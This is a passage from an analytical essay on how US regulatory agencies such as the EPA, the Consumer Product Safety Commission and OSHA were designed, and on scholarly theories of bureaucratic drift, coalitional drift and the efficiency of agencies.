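Nixon created the EPA through a reorganization plan, a procedure that reversed the usual advantage of those who want to block change. As the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* explains, a president's plan took effect unless one or both houses of Congress passed a resolution against it, so opponents had to assemble a majority to stop it. The resulting agency had a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, which is roughly the form that Moe says presidents prefer.

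Congress passed the Clean Air Act Amendments within weeks of the EPA's opening. Support was overwhelming, and the Senate vote was unanimous (Manheim 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*). The law set deadlines for the EPA to issue air quality standards and for states to meet them, and it required carmakers to cut their main emissions by 90 percent by the middle of the decade. It also let private citizens sue polluters, or sue the EPA's administrator for failing to do what the law required. An environmental group could therefore ask a judge to enforce a missed deadline, so Congress did not have to rely on Nixon's goodwill.

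Environmentalists gave up flexibility to get these protections. A sympathetic administrator who needed another year to get the science right could be sued as easily as a hostile one who was stalling. Some of the deadlines were also impossible to meet. Carmakers did not meet theirs, and Congress postponed them.

In 1971, Nixon's budget office began requiring the EPA to send its major draft rules to other departments, including Commerce, and to answer their comments before publishing the rules. George Shultz, who as Secretary of Labor had urged Congress to pass Nixon's job safety bill, headed the office. Congress had not voted for this review, which gave businesses that had lost in the Senate another chance to be heard inside the executive branch. Later presidents kept it in some form. Moe called the EPA "a confounding mixture of congressional and presidential bureaucracy."

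McCubbins and colleagues also used the EPA to support their own theory, in which the enacting coalition keeps control of the agency it creates. In 1970, Congress let the EPA make clean air rules informally, by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing the rule, with few further requirements. They interpret the tighter procedures of 1977 as the coalition's repair of this arrangement after unexpected court rulings. Courts matter more in this theory than in Moe's. According to Wikisum's notes on the article, a vague mandate and a weak standard of judicial review let judges make policy themselves, so a coalition that wants to preserve its bargain has to restrict the judges as well as the agency.

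Both readings predict deadlines and citizen suits, so these provisions cannot decide between them. McCubbins and colleagues can treat them as a coalition's instructions to its agent, and Moe can treat them as environmentalists' insurance against a president they distrusted. The unanimous vote is better evidence for McCubbins and colleagues, because it gives no sign that any senator meant the agency to fail. The 1970 procedures also include few of the hearings and appeals that opponents typically demand. The White House review is better evidence for Moe. Nixon joined the enacting coalition by signing the Act, but within a year he was imposing a procedure on the agency that the statute did not contain. McCubbins and colleagues expect politicians to be tempted to press an agency after the deal, but the safeguards they describe did not prevent Nixon from doing so.

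A third possibility is that some groups wanted the agency to work, but for purposes other than clean air. Navarro (1980) argued in *The politics of air pollution* that much of the Act, especially after 1977, served a powerful coalition of special interests, and that in some cases it produced more pollution. In a well-known example, the 1977 amendments pushed new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulfur coal. This protected jobs in the eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulfur. Eastern coal interests did not want to cripple the EPA, since they needed it to enforce the rule, but their influence still made air policy worse than it could have been for the money spent.

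### The Consumer Product Safety Commission and the offeror process

The Consumer Product Safety Commission came out of a different argument, over whether the president should control the agency. The Nixon administration wanted product safety to stay inside HEW. Consumer advocates and their allies in Congress wanted an independent commission, and the Consumer Product Safety Act (1972) gave them one, with five members. Congress also transferred responsibility for existing laws on hazardous products from other agencies to the commission. The commissioners were protected from dismissal until 2025, when President Trump dismissed three of them.

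Congress further insulated the commission from the White House four years later. The bill papers in the Ford Library (1976) include a clause that removed the commission's staff appointments from the approval of anyone in the Executive Office of the President. Someone in Congress evidently thought the White House could influence a commission through staff appointments even when it couldn't fire the commissioners.

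The oddest feature was the offeror process for writing safety standards. When the commission thought a product needed a standard, it had to publish a notice describing the product and its risks and inviting outsiders to submit an existing standard or offer to develop a new one. If technically competent groups made suitable offers, the commission had to accept at least one, and it could help pay the costs. Each group it accepted then normally had 150 days to deliver a draft. The commission had to wait until then to propose a rule of its own, take comments and hear objections.

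The arrangement offered something to both sides. Trade associations already had engineers and draft standards, so they could expect to do much of the writing. Consumer groups gained a formal right to draft, which they had lacked when industry bodies wrote voluntary standards. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, drafted the standard for power lawnmowers. The commission fared worst, since it had no control over the quality of the drafts and needed expert staff to check the engineering in them. Weingast (1978), in a thesis that tested competing theories of how industries capture their regulators, discussed the offeror process alongside the commission's "inadequate analytic capacity".

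Moe interpreted all this as "a means of political attack and defense". The theory he was criticizing had once been close to this interpretation. In a thesis that used the Consumer Product Safety Act as one of its cases, McCubbins (1983) proposed that the makeup of the industry and the preferences of interest groups largely determine the form of a regulatory law.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission issued few mandatory standards, although it was responsible for thousands of products. The early ones covered swimming-pool slides, architectural glass, matchbooks and power lawnmowers. A federal appeals court struck down parts of the pool-slide standard in 1978 because the evidence was too thin. The requirements of the offeror process must have taken time, but they may not have crippled the commission. The process ended in 1981, which makes a rough before-and-after comparison possible.

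According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended the standards section in 1976 and 1978, then rewrote it in August 1981 as part of that year's huge budget act, which opponents were unlikely to block for the sake of a small safety agency. The original arrangement lasted less than nine years, although Moe expected founding choices to be durable. Its replacement was more favorable to industry. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations, the agency must now rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and companies are likely to follow it. Private industry drafts most of these standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. Manufacturers no longer had to offer to write a rule for the government, because an adequate voluntary standard would usually keep the government from writing one.

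The commission's staff also fell by more than half between 1980 and 2007. After the offeror process ended, the commission therefore had both weaker legal power and a shrinking budget, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

A later change in the law suggests that an agency's design matters. In 2007 a wave of recalls, many of them of toys, alarmed the public, as the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008* recounts. The reform that followed ordered the commission to issue mandatory standards for cribs, strollers and other infant products, covering at least two categories every six months. The commission then wrote rules steadily in this one area, though its fixed terms and awkward history had not changed. It had more money by then, but most of the difference was probably that Congress had ordered the standards and dropped the presumption in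 favor of industry's own.

### How long standards take, and why

GAO studied the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 and found that OSHA took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, from publicly starting work on a standard to issuing it. On average, 39 of those months came after OSHA had published a proposal. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest, on construction scaffolds, took 19 years. According to *GAO Chief*, a report in the trade magazine EHS Today on a Senate hearing about the study, OSHA's average was 50 percent longer than the EPA's.

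Delays in issuing safety standards can lead to deaths. OSHA spent almost thirteen years on its lockout rule, which makes employers fit devices that stop heavy machinery from starting while someone is cleaning or repairing it. OSHA later credited the rule with a 55 percent drop in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. This is the agency's own estimate from a small group of companies, but even a much smaller effect would mean that workers died because of the delay.

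We can learn little from these figures about the effects of the review commission, the concession that business most clearly won in 1970. The commission hears appeals against citations and has no part in writing standards. It may have affected enforcement, but it cannot explain why a scaffold rule took 19 years. A fair test of whether opponents crippled the agency has to look at the features that affect standards.

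The officials and experts whom GAO interviewed blamed procedural requirements added since 1980, shifting priorities inside OSHA, and the demanding standard that courts apply to its rules. The added requirements resemble the "objective" assessments that Moe says opponents want. OSHA must estimate costs and benefits under an executive order and, for the biggest rules, submit its science to peer review. Since 1996 it has also had to convene a panel of small businesses, which takes several months, before proposing a rule that would significantly affect many such businesses. Designing an industry survey and getting the budget office's approval for it takes at least a year.

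But Congress and presidents imposed most of these requirements on regulators generally. The EPA also has to do cost-benefit analysis and hold small business panels, and it still finishes its rules sooner. The requirements may explain why American regulation is slow, but they cannot by themselves explain why OSHA is slower.

GAO's comparison with mine safety is more useful for judging the split between OSHA and its researchers. The Mine Safety and Health Administration is also in the Labor Department and also depends on NIOSH, which belongs to a different department. The mine agency's officials said they benefited from a NIOSH group that works only on mining and from the knowledge of their own inspectors, who visit every mine at least twice a year. OSHA has no such group and had not consistently worked with NIOSH. So having research in another department did not have to be a serious handicap,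 and it mattered less than OSHA's lack of a dedicated research staff and the small number of people it has to cover nearly every industry in the country.

Deadlines made a bigger difference. Congress or a court had set a timetable for 9 of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100. EPA officials told GAO that they found it easier to set standards because the Clean Air Act requires them to set certain ones and review them regularly, which the OSHA statute does not. Moe listed agency-forcing mechanisms among OSHA's burdens, but on this evidence OSHA might have done better with more of them. However, the faster times may not be due to deadlines alone. Congress probably imposes timetables where the hazard is obvious and support is strong, and for at least three of the nine standards it also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures.

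#### Courts, budgets and presidents

The courts share much of the responsibility. Judges have held that OSHA must show, industry by industry, that a standard is technologically and economically feasible. To do this, OSHA's staff visit worksites, usually only those where the employer agrees to let them in. The Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, required OSHA to prove more. After two adverse decisions on benzene, OSHA did not issue a permanent standard for seven years, and people GAO interviewed said the agency had a lasting fear of setting standards at all. Another court threw out OSHA's attempt to update its exposure limits for many chemicals at once. These rulings are hard to separate from the agency's design, because Congress chose the standard of review and wrote the law the judges were interpreting.

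Lack of money is a simpler possible explanation for how few standards OSHA has finished. Each standard needs a team of at least five people, and people GAO interviewed said that work on one urgent standard drew attention away from several others. With twice the staff, the agency would presumably have finished more standards under the same statute. Budgets matter even more for enforcement. KBIA's *Missouri outdoor workers face growing heat risks with federal protections in flux* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO counted 19 OSHA inspectors for Missouri's nearly 3 million workers in 2026. Several outdoor workers there told the station that they had rarely or never seen an inspector. The right to request an inspection helps workers less when OSHA has so few inspectors to send.

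Presidents' hostility to regulation explains less than one might expect about how many standards OSHA issued. GAO's list, sorted by date, shows 18 final standards in Reagan's eight years, 15 in the first President Bush's four, 16 in Clinton's eight, and 7 in the second President Bush's eight. Reagan wanted less regulation, yet OSHA issued more standards under him than under Clinton. But GAO counted updates as well as new standards, so some of those issued under Reagan may have been modest. The count also leaves out how strict the rules were and which proposals OSHA abandoned. A president can also help undo a standard finished under his predecessor. In November 2000, after more than eight years of preparation, OSHA issued a rule on ergonomics, covering injuries from lifting and repetitive work. Congress canceled it a few months later, with the second President Bush's signature.

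Presidents can also delay rules from agencies they support. In 2012, under President Obama, a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that the White House budget office had held OSHA's proposal on silica, a dust that scars the lungs, for a year, on top of eight years of other work. OSHA had estimated that a tighter limit would prevent 60 deaths a year. The witness counted the delay from 1974, when federal researchers first recommended the lower limit. This illustrates Moe's point that presidents add a layer of their own to agencies they support, because Obama's appointees ran both OSHA and the budget office.

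#### The heat rule

OSHA still has no heat standard. In July 2024, under President Biden, it proposed one that would require employers to provide water, rest breaks and other protections when temperatures are high. As of August 2026, under President Trump, the agency intended to publish a revised proposal by the end of the year and expected a final rule by October 2027, according to Inside Climate News' *OSHA proposed heat protections for workers* (2026). Neither date is binding. A final rule in October 2027 would come 39 months after the original proposal, the same as the average GAO found for 1981 to 2010.

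So far, the change of president has not made the rule unusually slow by OSHA's standards. But it may change what the rule requires, since KBIA reported in September that the agency was considering a less restrictive version. In April, OSHA revised the enforcement program that covers heat in the meantime. The revision dropped a goal of doubling the number of inspections, but National Law Review's *Record Temperatures Underscore Employer Compliance With Heat Safety Laws* (2026) notes that it also added 22 industries to OSHA's target list.

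Opponents in Congress want to go further. In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would prevent the Labor Department from finalizing this rule or any like it, according to *As Congress Moves to Hamper Worker Heat Protections* (2026), a statement from the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups. The bill's sponsor, Indiana Republican Mark Messmer, called the proposed rule "overly burdensome" to businesses, according to WXPR's *Outdoor workers can buckle under extreme heat in Michigan and Wisconsin* (2026). The bill faces the same veto points as any other. Opponents who only want to delay the rule don't need the bill, because the rulemaking process already allows long delays.

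Meanwhile, workers depend on two older parts of the bargain, the general duty clause and the state plans. The general duty clause, which goes back to a clause in Johnson's bill, requires employers to keep workplaces free of serious recognized hazards even where no specific standard exists. OSHA can cite an employer under it after a heat death, but has to prove the hazard case by case. Under the state plans, California, Maryland and Oregon run their own safety programs and have adopted heat rules. Missouri has no heat rule and relies on federal inspectors. Business lobbied for a larger state role in 1970 because it feared Washington would regulate too much, but some states have now gone further than Washington on heat.

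## Bureaucratic drift against coalitional drift, 1987 to 1999

If OSHA's heat rule ends up weaker than the version the agency proposed in 2024, the likely reason is that a different president now chooses its leaders. In the 1980s, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast built their model mainly for a different problem, an agency that departs from what the politicians who created it want while they are still in office.

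A simple example shows how the two kinds of drift differ. Suppose the strictness of a safety policy runs from 0 to 10, and the coalition that passes the statute wants 3. The agency's career staff have aims of their own and, left alone, would settle at 5. That gap of 2 is bureaucratic drift. Now suppose a rival coalition that wants 8 wins the next election and can tell the agency what to do. Policy moves to 8 without any change to the statute. It is now 5 points from what the first coalition wanted, and that gap is coalitional drift.

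In a commentary published with the 1989 article by McCubbins and colleagues in the *Virginia Law Review*, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued that the enacting coalition must protect its deal from later coalitions as well as from the agency. The two kinds of protection conflict. The coalition uses budgets, appointments and hearings to keep the agency near 3, but an agency that responds quickly to the current committee chairman will also respond quickly to his successors. If the coalition makes the agency hard for anyone to direct, the rival can't move it to 8, but the staff can move it to 5.

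Shepsle, a political scientist at Harvard, developed this tradeoff in a 1992 comment titled "Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency". A plan is time-consistent if the people who have to carry it out will still want to when the time comes. Politicians can't fix the problem by promising to leave the agency alone. Shepsle (1999) explained in *The political economy of state reform* that nobody believes a promise that its maker will later have the power and a reason to break. He compares the remedy to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. A legislature does something similar when it bars amendments to a committee's bill, since the committee may otherwise refuse to send the bill to the floor. Insulating an agency, however, binds people who have not yet taken office and who made no promise.

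### An example over two periods

Suppose that in each period the coalition loses the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal of 3. A miss of 2 gives a loss of 4, and a miss of 5 gives a loss of 25. Modelers often assume squared losses because they penalize large misses disproportionately. The coalition governs in the first period, and the rival takes over in the second with probability p.

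A responsive agency gives the coalition exactly what it wants now, so the loss is 0. Later the loss is 25 if the rival is in charge and 0 if not, which averages 25p, where p is the chance that the coalition loses power. An insulated agency sets policy at 5 in both periods, for a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8. Insulation is therefore better when 25p is more than 8, or when p is above 0.32, so a one-in-three chance of losing power is enough, as it was with the tenants' housing inspectorate.

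The answer depends on the agency's staff. If the insulated agency settles at 6, the coalition loses 9 + 9 = 18, and insulation is better only when p is above 0.72. At 7 the coalition loses 32, which is more than it would lose with a responsive agency even if it were certain to be thrown out. This helps explain why Moe's interest groups care so much about hiring professionals whose behavior they can predict. The threshold also depends on the number of later periods. With three, and the same chance of a rival government in each, the coalition loses 16 with an insulated agency at 5 and an expected 75p with a responsive one, so the threshold falls to about 0.21.

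The rival may want the insulated agency too. With an agency at 5, it loses 9 in each period, or 18 altogether, while with a responsive agency it loses 25 in the first period alone. It would therefore accept insulation even if it were sure of winning the election. So when p is above 0.32, both sides prefer the insulated agency, and neither has to be trying to weaken it or making a concession. This depends on the staff being between the two sides. If the staff drifted to 1, the coalition would still lose 8, but the rival would lose 98 and would object.

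These sums include only the two coalitions' losses. A voter who elects the rival to get 8 and still gets 5 might reasonably question the purpose of the election. Shepsle had this objection to insulation in general. In his 1999 article, prepared for Colombia's planning department, he criticized World Bank economists for wanting to shield policy from politicians. Elected politicians think only a few years ahead, he argued, because they must answer to voters.

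Shepsle proposed instead using some people's ambition to check other people's. In his parable, an old farmer is tempted to eat the goose that lays golden eggs, but he needs his eldest son's help to kill it, and the son, who will inherit the goose, refuses. In government, senior officials would depend on juniors who hope to succeed them. This might well stop a president from wrecking an agency for a quick gain. It does much less to prevent coalitional drift, since a junior official who shares the rival's aims will help move policy to 8.

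### Can the founding design limit both?

Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued in *Organizational Design and Political Control of Administrative Agencies* (1992) that the coalition can do better than the tradeoff suggests, because an agency's initial design can limit both kinds of drift. He stressed the choice of whether an agency should regulate one industry or several. A single-industry agency hears mostly from that industry, whoever is in government. If the coalition meant to favor that industry, the industry's firms will complain when either the staff or a new president's appointees depart from the deal.

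In his 1992 comment, Shepsle replied that a coalition that reduces one kind of drift should expect more of the other. Macey's device also suits some coalitions much better than others. It helps a coalition that wants to please a well-organized industry, but the unions that wanted OSHA needed an agency that covered nearly every workplace in the country, against the wishes of most employers.

By 1999, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing jointly as McNollgast, were treating both drifts as serious, calling them "agency drift" and "political drift". In the model in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast 1999), procedures raise the cost of a decision, and they raise it more the further the decision departs from the coalition's deal, because the agency needs more evidence to defend a large departure in court. This holds whether the wish to depart comes from the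 staff or from the president who appointed the agency's leaders.

To add this to the example, suppose that the agency's penalty for departing from 3 is the square of the departure, and that whoever runs the agency weighs this equally against the square of the distance from their own ideal. Staff who want 5 will then settle at 4, and new leaders who want 8 will settle at 5.5. Both drifts are half as large as before, which supports Macey. But the coalition's losses all fall to a quarter of what they were, so it now loses 2 with the insulated agency and 6.25p with the responsive one, and the threshold is still 0.32. The coalition is better off but faces the same choice as before, which supports Shepsle.

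The threshold would move if the procedures restrained one group more than the other. If they held back new leaders more than career staff, for instance, the coalition could accept the risk of keeping the agency responsive. In McNollgast's model, procedures also impose a fixed burden on the agency, even when it does exactly what the coalition wanted.

### The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the basic rules for nearly all federal agencies outside defense. Before making a rule, an agency must announce it and let people comment. In individual cases, the officials who investigate or prosecute may not also decide. Courts can strike down arbitrary or unlawful decisions. The House and Senate passed the Act without a recorded vote, and most legal scholars have treated it as an uncontroversial statement of fair practice.

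McNollgast ask why, in that case, it took more than a decade, and why supporters of President Roosevelt's New Deal opposed such laws until 1946 and then helped to pass one. Their model predicts that a coalition will do without procedures only if its members want much the same policies and can appoint officials who want them too. The New Dealers were roughly in this position in the mid-1930s. They imposed few procedures on the new agencies and often limited review by the courts, which were full of Republican appointees. Within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration, judges had issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws.

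Republicans and southern Democrats wanted much tighter procedures. Their main attempt, the Walter-Logan bill of 1940, would have given the courts broad power over agency rules, but it exempted most agencies older than the New Deal. Congress passed it, Roosevelt vetoed it, and the House failed to override the veto.

By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, and his party expected to lose Congress that autumn and perhaps the presidency in 1948. Responsive agencies had helped the New Dealers, but a Republican president could soon use them to dismantle New Deal policy without passing a law. The courts had also changed, because Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower federal judges. McNollgast conclude that the New Dealers accepted procedures and judicial review in order to "hard wire" their policies. With the Act in place, a Republican president would probably need both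 houses of Congress to undo them. In the example's terms, the New Dealers' estimate of p had gone up.

The evidence for this is uneven. Because there was no recorded vote on the Act, McNollgast studied the votes on Walter-Logan. In the House, Republicans voted for it 151 to 2 and southern Democrats 84 to 21, while northern Democrats voted against it 71 to 45. Members' economic views, measured from their other votes, strongly predicted their support, even among Democrats alone. Their views on civil rights did not, although under the model they should have mattered too. The votes are good evidence that in 1940 the New Deal's opponents were using procedure against it. They don't explain why the New Dealers changed their minds six years later, and that part of the argument depends on timing.

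#### Why did Republicans agree?

Schwartz (1999), in *Comment on “The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act,” by McNollgast*, accepted that fights over procedure are usually fights over substance, but he thought the Republicans' behavior made no sense on this account. They had a good chance of controlling both Congress and the presidency within two years, while the courts would stay Democratic for a long time. If they waited, they might inherit agencies with few restraints and judges with little power to interfere. If they lost in 1948, the Democrats would probably still want the Act, and the Republicans could agree to it then.

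McNollgast's answer is that Republicans who won everything could repeal the New Deal by statute, Act or no Act, and that if they didn't win, the Act would at least slow down the next round of regulation. Schwartz found this unpersuasive, but his own argument has a weak step. The New Dealers were offering the Act because they were afraid of losing. If they had won in 1948 without it, they would have had less reason to offer it again, and in fact Truman did win that year and the Democrats took back Congress. Republicans had also been trying to get a law like this for more than a decade and had got nothing. George Shepherd's 1996 history of the Act, which McNollgast quote, describes them as supporting it grudgingly for fear of upsetting a fragile compromise. (Shepherd had been McNollgast's research assistant on the project, so this isn't quite independent support.)

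Schwartz still has a point about how much the Republicans gave up. The rival in the example gladly accepted an insulated agency because the staff had drifted toward the rival's own position. The Act was less attractive to Republicans because it held policy close to where the New Dealers had left it.

Schwartz also asked why Congress restrained all the agencies together instead of only the few that mattered most. Republicans targeted a single agency in 1947, when they passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which severely constrained the National Labor Relations Board, the New Deal agency they disliked most. Schwartz suggested that lawyers' interests might explain the broader approach. More procedure in every agency meant more work for lawyers, including the New Deal lawyers who had staffed the agencies and helped to write the 1946 Act. The American Bar Association had drafted the first general bill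 on administrative procedure in 1933 and backed Walter-Logan, and many people called the bill that became the 1946 Act "the ABA bill". Schwartz's explanation accounts for the Act's breadth better than McNollgast's does, but it doesn't explain the date, because the bar had wanted such a law for thirteen years.

Others doubt that the New Deal was the main issue. Rabkin (2023) objects that calling the Act a compromise between the New Deal's supporters and opponents reduces the legal debates of the 1930s to a partisan dispute and leaves out other problems that the Attorney General's committee on administrative procedure had thought worth fixing. *The Decision of 1946* treats the Act as half of a settlement among members of Congress from across the ideological spectrum. They accepted the New Deal agencies as legitimate and meant to restrain them mostly through stronger congressional committees,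 and only partly through procedure. On that account, the settlement failed within a few years. Neither reading rules out McNollgast's, since some members could have wanted fairness or a stronger Congress while others wanted protection from the next president.

If the New Dealers did mean to lock in their policies, they were relying on judges, whom a later president could replace. According to McNollgast, this protection worked in the early 1980s, when lower courts with many Carter appointees blocked attempts by Reagan's officials to roll back regulation. Then in 1984 a more conservative Supreme Court ruled in *Chevron* that agencies could interpret unclear statutes for themselves, a rule that stood until 2024. The decision gave new leaders much of the freedom that the Administrative Procedure Act had been supposed to deny them.

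### When the world changes and the statute does not

A policy can also move away from what the legislators who passed it wanted when the agency is obedient and no election has changed anything. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel 2012, published in final form in 2014) studies this third kind of drift, in which circumstances change while the law stays the same. Medicare's rules produce different results as the population ages and companies invent new drugs. A tax rule that originally encouraged investment in real estate now lets private equity managers pay a lower rate on their fees. Callander and Krehbiel call this "political drift", which is confusing because McNollgast use the same phrase for coalitional drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) uses the clearer term "policy drift".

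In Callander and Krehbiel's model, the outcome is the policy plus the state of the world, which may shift up or down by a fixed amount between two periods. Suppose a new law needs the votes of three legislators, who want outcomes of 0, 3 and 6. They write a policy of 3 into the statute, and then the state of the world shifts up or down by 2, so the outcome becomes 5 or 1. As in the earlier pollution example, they can't correct the outcome, because the legislator who wants 6 vetoes any move down from 5 and the one who wants 0 vetoes any move up from 1.

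Before the shift happens, however, all three would rather leave the matter to an agency that adjusts the policy to keep the outcome at 3. The legislator who wants 0 expects to lose either 1 or 25 under the fixed statute, an average of 13, but only 9 with the agency. The one who wants 6 faces the same numbers, and the one who wants 3 expects to lose 4 under the statute and nothing with the agency. Each expects to gain 4 by delegating. Legislators can therefore agree to give up control even when they could never agree on an amendment, and Callander and Krehbiel call the agency's freedom from interference "a feature, and not a bug". They add that legislators seldom get the full benefit in equilibrium, because those who control the agenda use delegation to gain at the expense of the others.

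Their agency has the same aims in both periods, so the model leaves out coalitional drift. We can include it by comparing three designs for the original coalition, which wants 3 and may face a rival that wants 8. The figures assume that the statute survives the election and that the legislature is too divided to amend it.

| Design | Cost now | Expected cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive agency | 0 | 25p | 25p |
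| Insulated agency that settles at 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Statute that fixes the policy at 3, if the world shifts by 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The same statute, if the world shifts by 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If conditions are fairly stable, the detailed statute does better than the insulated agency, and it does better than the responsive agency when p is above 0.16. If conditions shift more, the insulated agency does better than the statute because its staff can adapt. The table favors the statute, however, because it assumes that legislators know from the start which policy will produce an outcome of 3. On many technical subjects they don't, which is why they created an agency.

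## Is a badly designed agency inefficient? Replies of 1999 to 2006

Every design in that table has drawbacks for the coalition, which picks the one whose drawbacks are smallest overall. Moe judged American agencies by a stricter standard, the agency that a secure group would build for effectiveness alone, and by that standard nearly all of them are badly designed. The economist Oliver Williamson objected that this comparison cannot show that an agency is inefficient.

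### Williamson's test

Williamson (1999) began *Public and Private Bureaucracies* with the puzzle that governments rely heavily on public bureaus, yet people believe that bureaus are inefficient compared with both an ideal and private firms. His field, transaction cost economics, studies the costs of making, monitoring and enforcing agreements, and it compares real arrangements with one another. In an earlier passage, which *Bureaucracy* reproduces, he wrote that the costs of a particular hierarchy are "neither here nor there" if every feasible alternative costs as much.

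He drew from this a test called remediableness. An existing arrangement is presumed efficient unless a critic can describe an alternative that was feasible and would have brought a net gain after the cost of adopting it.

Suppose the effective housing inspectorate would be worth 100 a year to the tenants and cost the landlords 50, while the weak one would be worth 40 and cost the landlords 30. The net benefit is then 50 a year with the effective agency, 10 with the weak one, and 0 with no agency. The weak agency wastes 40 a year compared with the effective one. But if the landlords' allies can block the effective agency, the only choice is between the weak agency and none, and the weak one is better.

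The tenants could try to pay the landlords to accept the effective agency. That agency would cost the landlords an extra 20 and bring the tenants an extra 60, so any yearly payment between 20 and 60 would leave both sides better off. If arranging the payment, perhaps as a tax break, took less than 40 a year in effort and expense, the weak agency would fail the test. But a later Congress could cancel the tax break and keep the inspectors, so the landlords have good reason to refuse. Under Williamson's test, that difficulty counts as a cost like any other.

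Much of what Moe disliked about OSHA meets this standard, because the agency's supporters lacked the votes for anything stronger. The fair comparison may be with no law, or with a law passed later.

Williamson also argued that bureaus suit some tasks better than firms do, and his main example was foreign affairs. If a government paid its ambassadors a bonus for each treaty they signed, they would have a reason to sign treaties that didn't serve the country. Secure jobs, flat pay and heavy procedure look wasteful in a company, but they make sense where the government mostly needs loyalty and honest reporting. The features that critics list as defects may therefore be the reason for using a bureau.

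A design that passes the test can fail it later. The economics blog antidismal (2011), citing a comment by W. Bentley MacLeod on Williamson's article, points out that entrepreneurs profit by finding ways to cut transaction costs. When they succeed, they create new feasible alternatives, so a government service that was once the best option may no longer be.

### Which charges of deliberate failure survive

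A defender of Moe could reply that the test is too easy to pass. If the landlords' resistance counts as a limit on what is feasible, almost any agency that came out of hard bargaining will pass, and "efficient" no longer separates good agencies from bad ones. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone may be making his best available choice, but it would be odd to call the arrangement efficient and leave out the gang. The comparison is unfair to landlords, who have every right to oppose a bill, but it shows that the verdict depends on whose power the analyst takes as given. Agencies also face little of the competition that Williamson credited with limiting waste in firms, so there is less reason to presume that they are efficient.

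A better reply is that Moe and Williamson were mostly answering different questions. Williamson wanted to know whether a better agency was available, and Moe wanted to know why agencies work as they do. An appeals commission can be necessary to win the deciding votes and can also slow enforcement because the people who demanded it wanted that. The remediableness test is irrelevant to the claim about motive, which has to be checked against the record of who proposed the commission and what they wanted from it.

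The claim that opponents write obstacles into agencies still holds wherever the record supports it, and nobody disputes that an agency performs worse than some imaginable one. But neither point shows that Congress passed up a better agency. To show that, a critic has to find the votes that would have passed a better design, or a provision that won no votes. OSHA's separation from its research institute may be such a provision, since it was not a concession to anyone, but one of the two rival departments would probably have objected to any other arrangement.

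### Bureaus that outgrew their designs

Moe and Williamson both judge an agency largely by the bargain that created it. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, gives reasons to doubt that the bargain determines so much. He compared the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between the Civil War and the New Deal, using more than 50,000 pages of primary documents and data on more than 7,000 civil servants. He defines a bureau as autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians and organized interests defer to them despite preferring something else.

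His opening case is the forestry bureau in the Department of Agriculture, led by Gifford Pinchot. The bureau employed foresters but managed no federal forests, because the Interior Department controlled the forest reserves. Pinchot wanted the reserves, and he planned to charge for their use and restrict grazing. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, soon to be Speaker of the House, attacked the proposed transfer on the House floor and called the bureau a "cheat and a fraud".

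Pinchot spent the next two years building support. He publicized the bureau's work, drew on friends in professional and scientific circles, and persuaded much of the press that nobody else in the country knew as much about forests. He also assembled a coalition whose members agreed on little besides the transfer: the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Audubon Society, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organizations and the National Board of Trade. Important members of the House Public Lands Committee who had applauded Cannon in 1903 changed sides. Congress approved the transfer in 1905.

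Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not anticipated in the 1905 act. Western politicians complained that he was making law himself, and that his office mailed more than nine million circulars a year to sway public opinion. Congress retaliated in 1907 by barring the president from creating new reserves in six western states without its consent. President Taft dismissed Pinchot in 1910, but the bureau kept the forests and still runs them within the Department of Agriculture.

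Nobody had planned any of this when they set the bureau up, and formal powers predicted very little about independence across Carpenter's three departments. Interior controlled vast public lands, Civil War pensions and, from 1902, more than $100 million in discretionary money for irrigation, but Carpenter judges it perhaps the weakest agency in American government before the New Deal. Agriculture was one of the smallest departments but became one of the most independent. He attributes the difference to reputation and networks. Politicians defer to a bureau when they believe nobody else can do its job and when its supporters are too varied for any one party or interest to control.

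Insulation did not produce this kind of autonomy either. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, was the model independent commission, yet Carpenter finds that it took orders from the dominant coalitions in Congress. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railroads' assets. Politicians expected this to take ten years, but even crude estimates were not ready until 1933. Every year from 1926 to 1928, the commission asked Congress to relieve it of planning railroad mergers.

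McNollgast thought the New Dealers could "hard wire" their policies through procedure. Carpenter writes that "legislation cannot hard-wire administrative outcomes". They disagree less than these quotations suggest, because McNollgast were explaining how a coalition stops an agency from departing from a policy, while Carpenter was explaining how some bureaus acquire new policies. Moe's theory allows for career staff who join the struggle over structure, but it is less able to explain staff who win over the interest groups, because it starts from the groups' demands.

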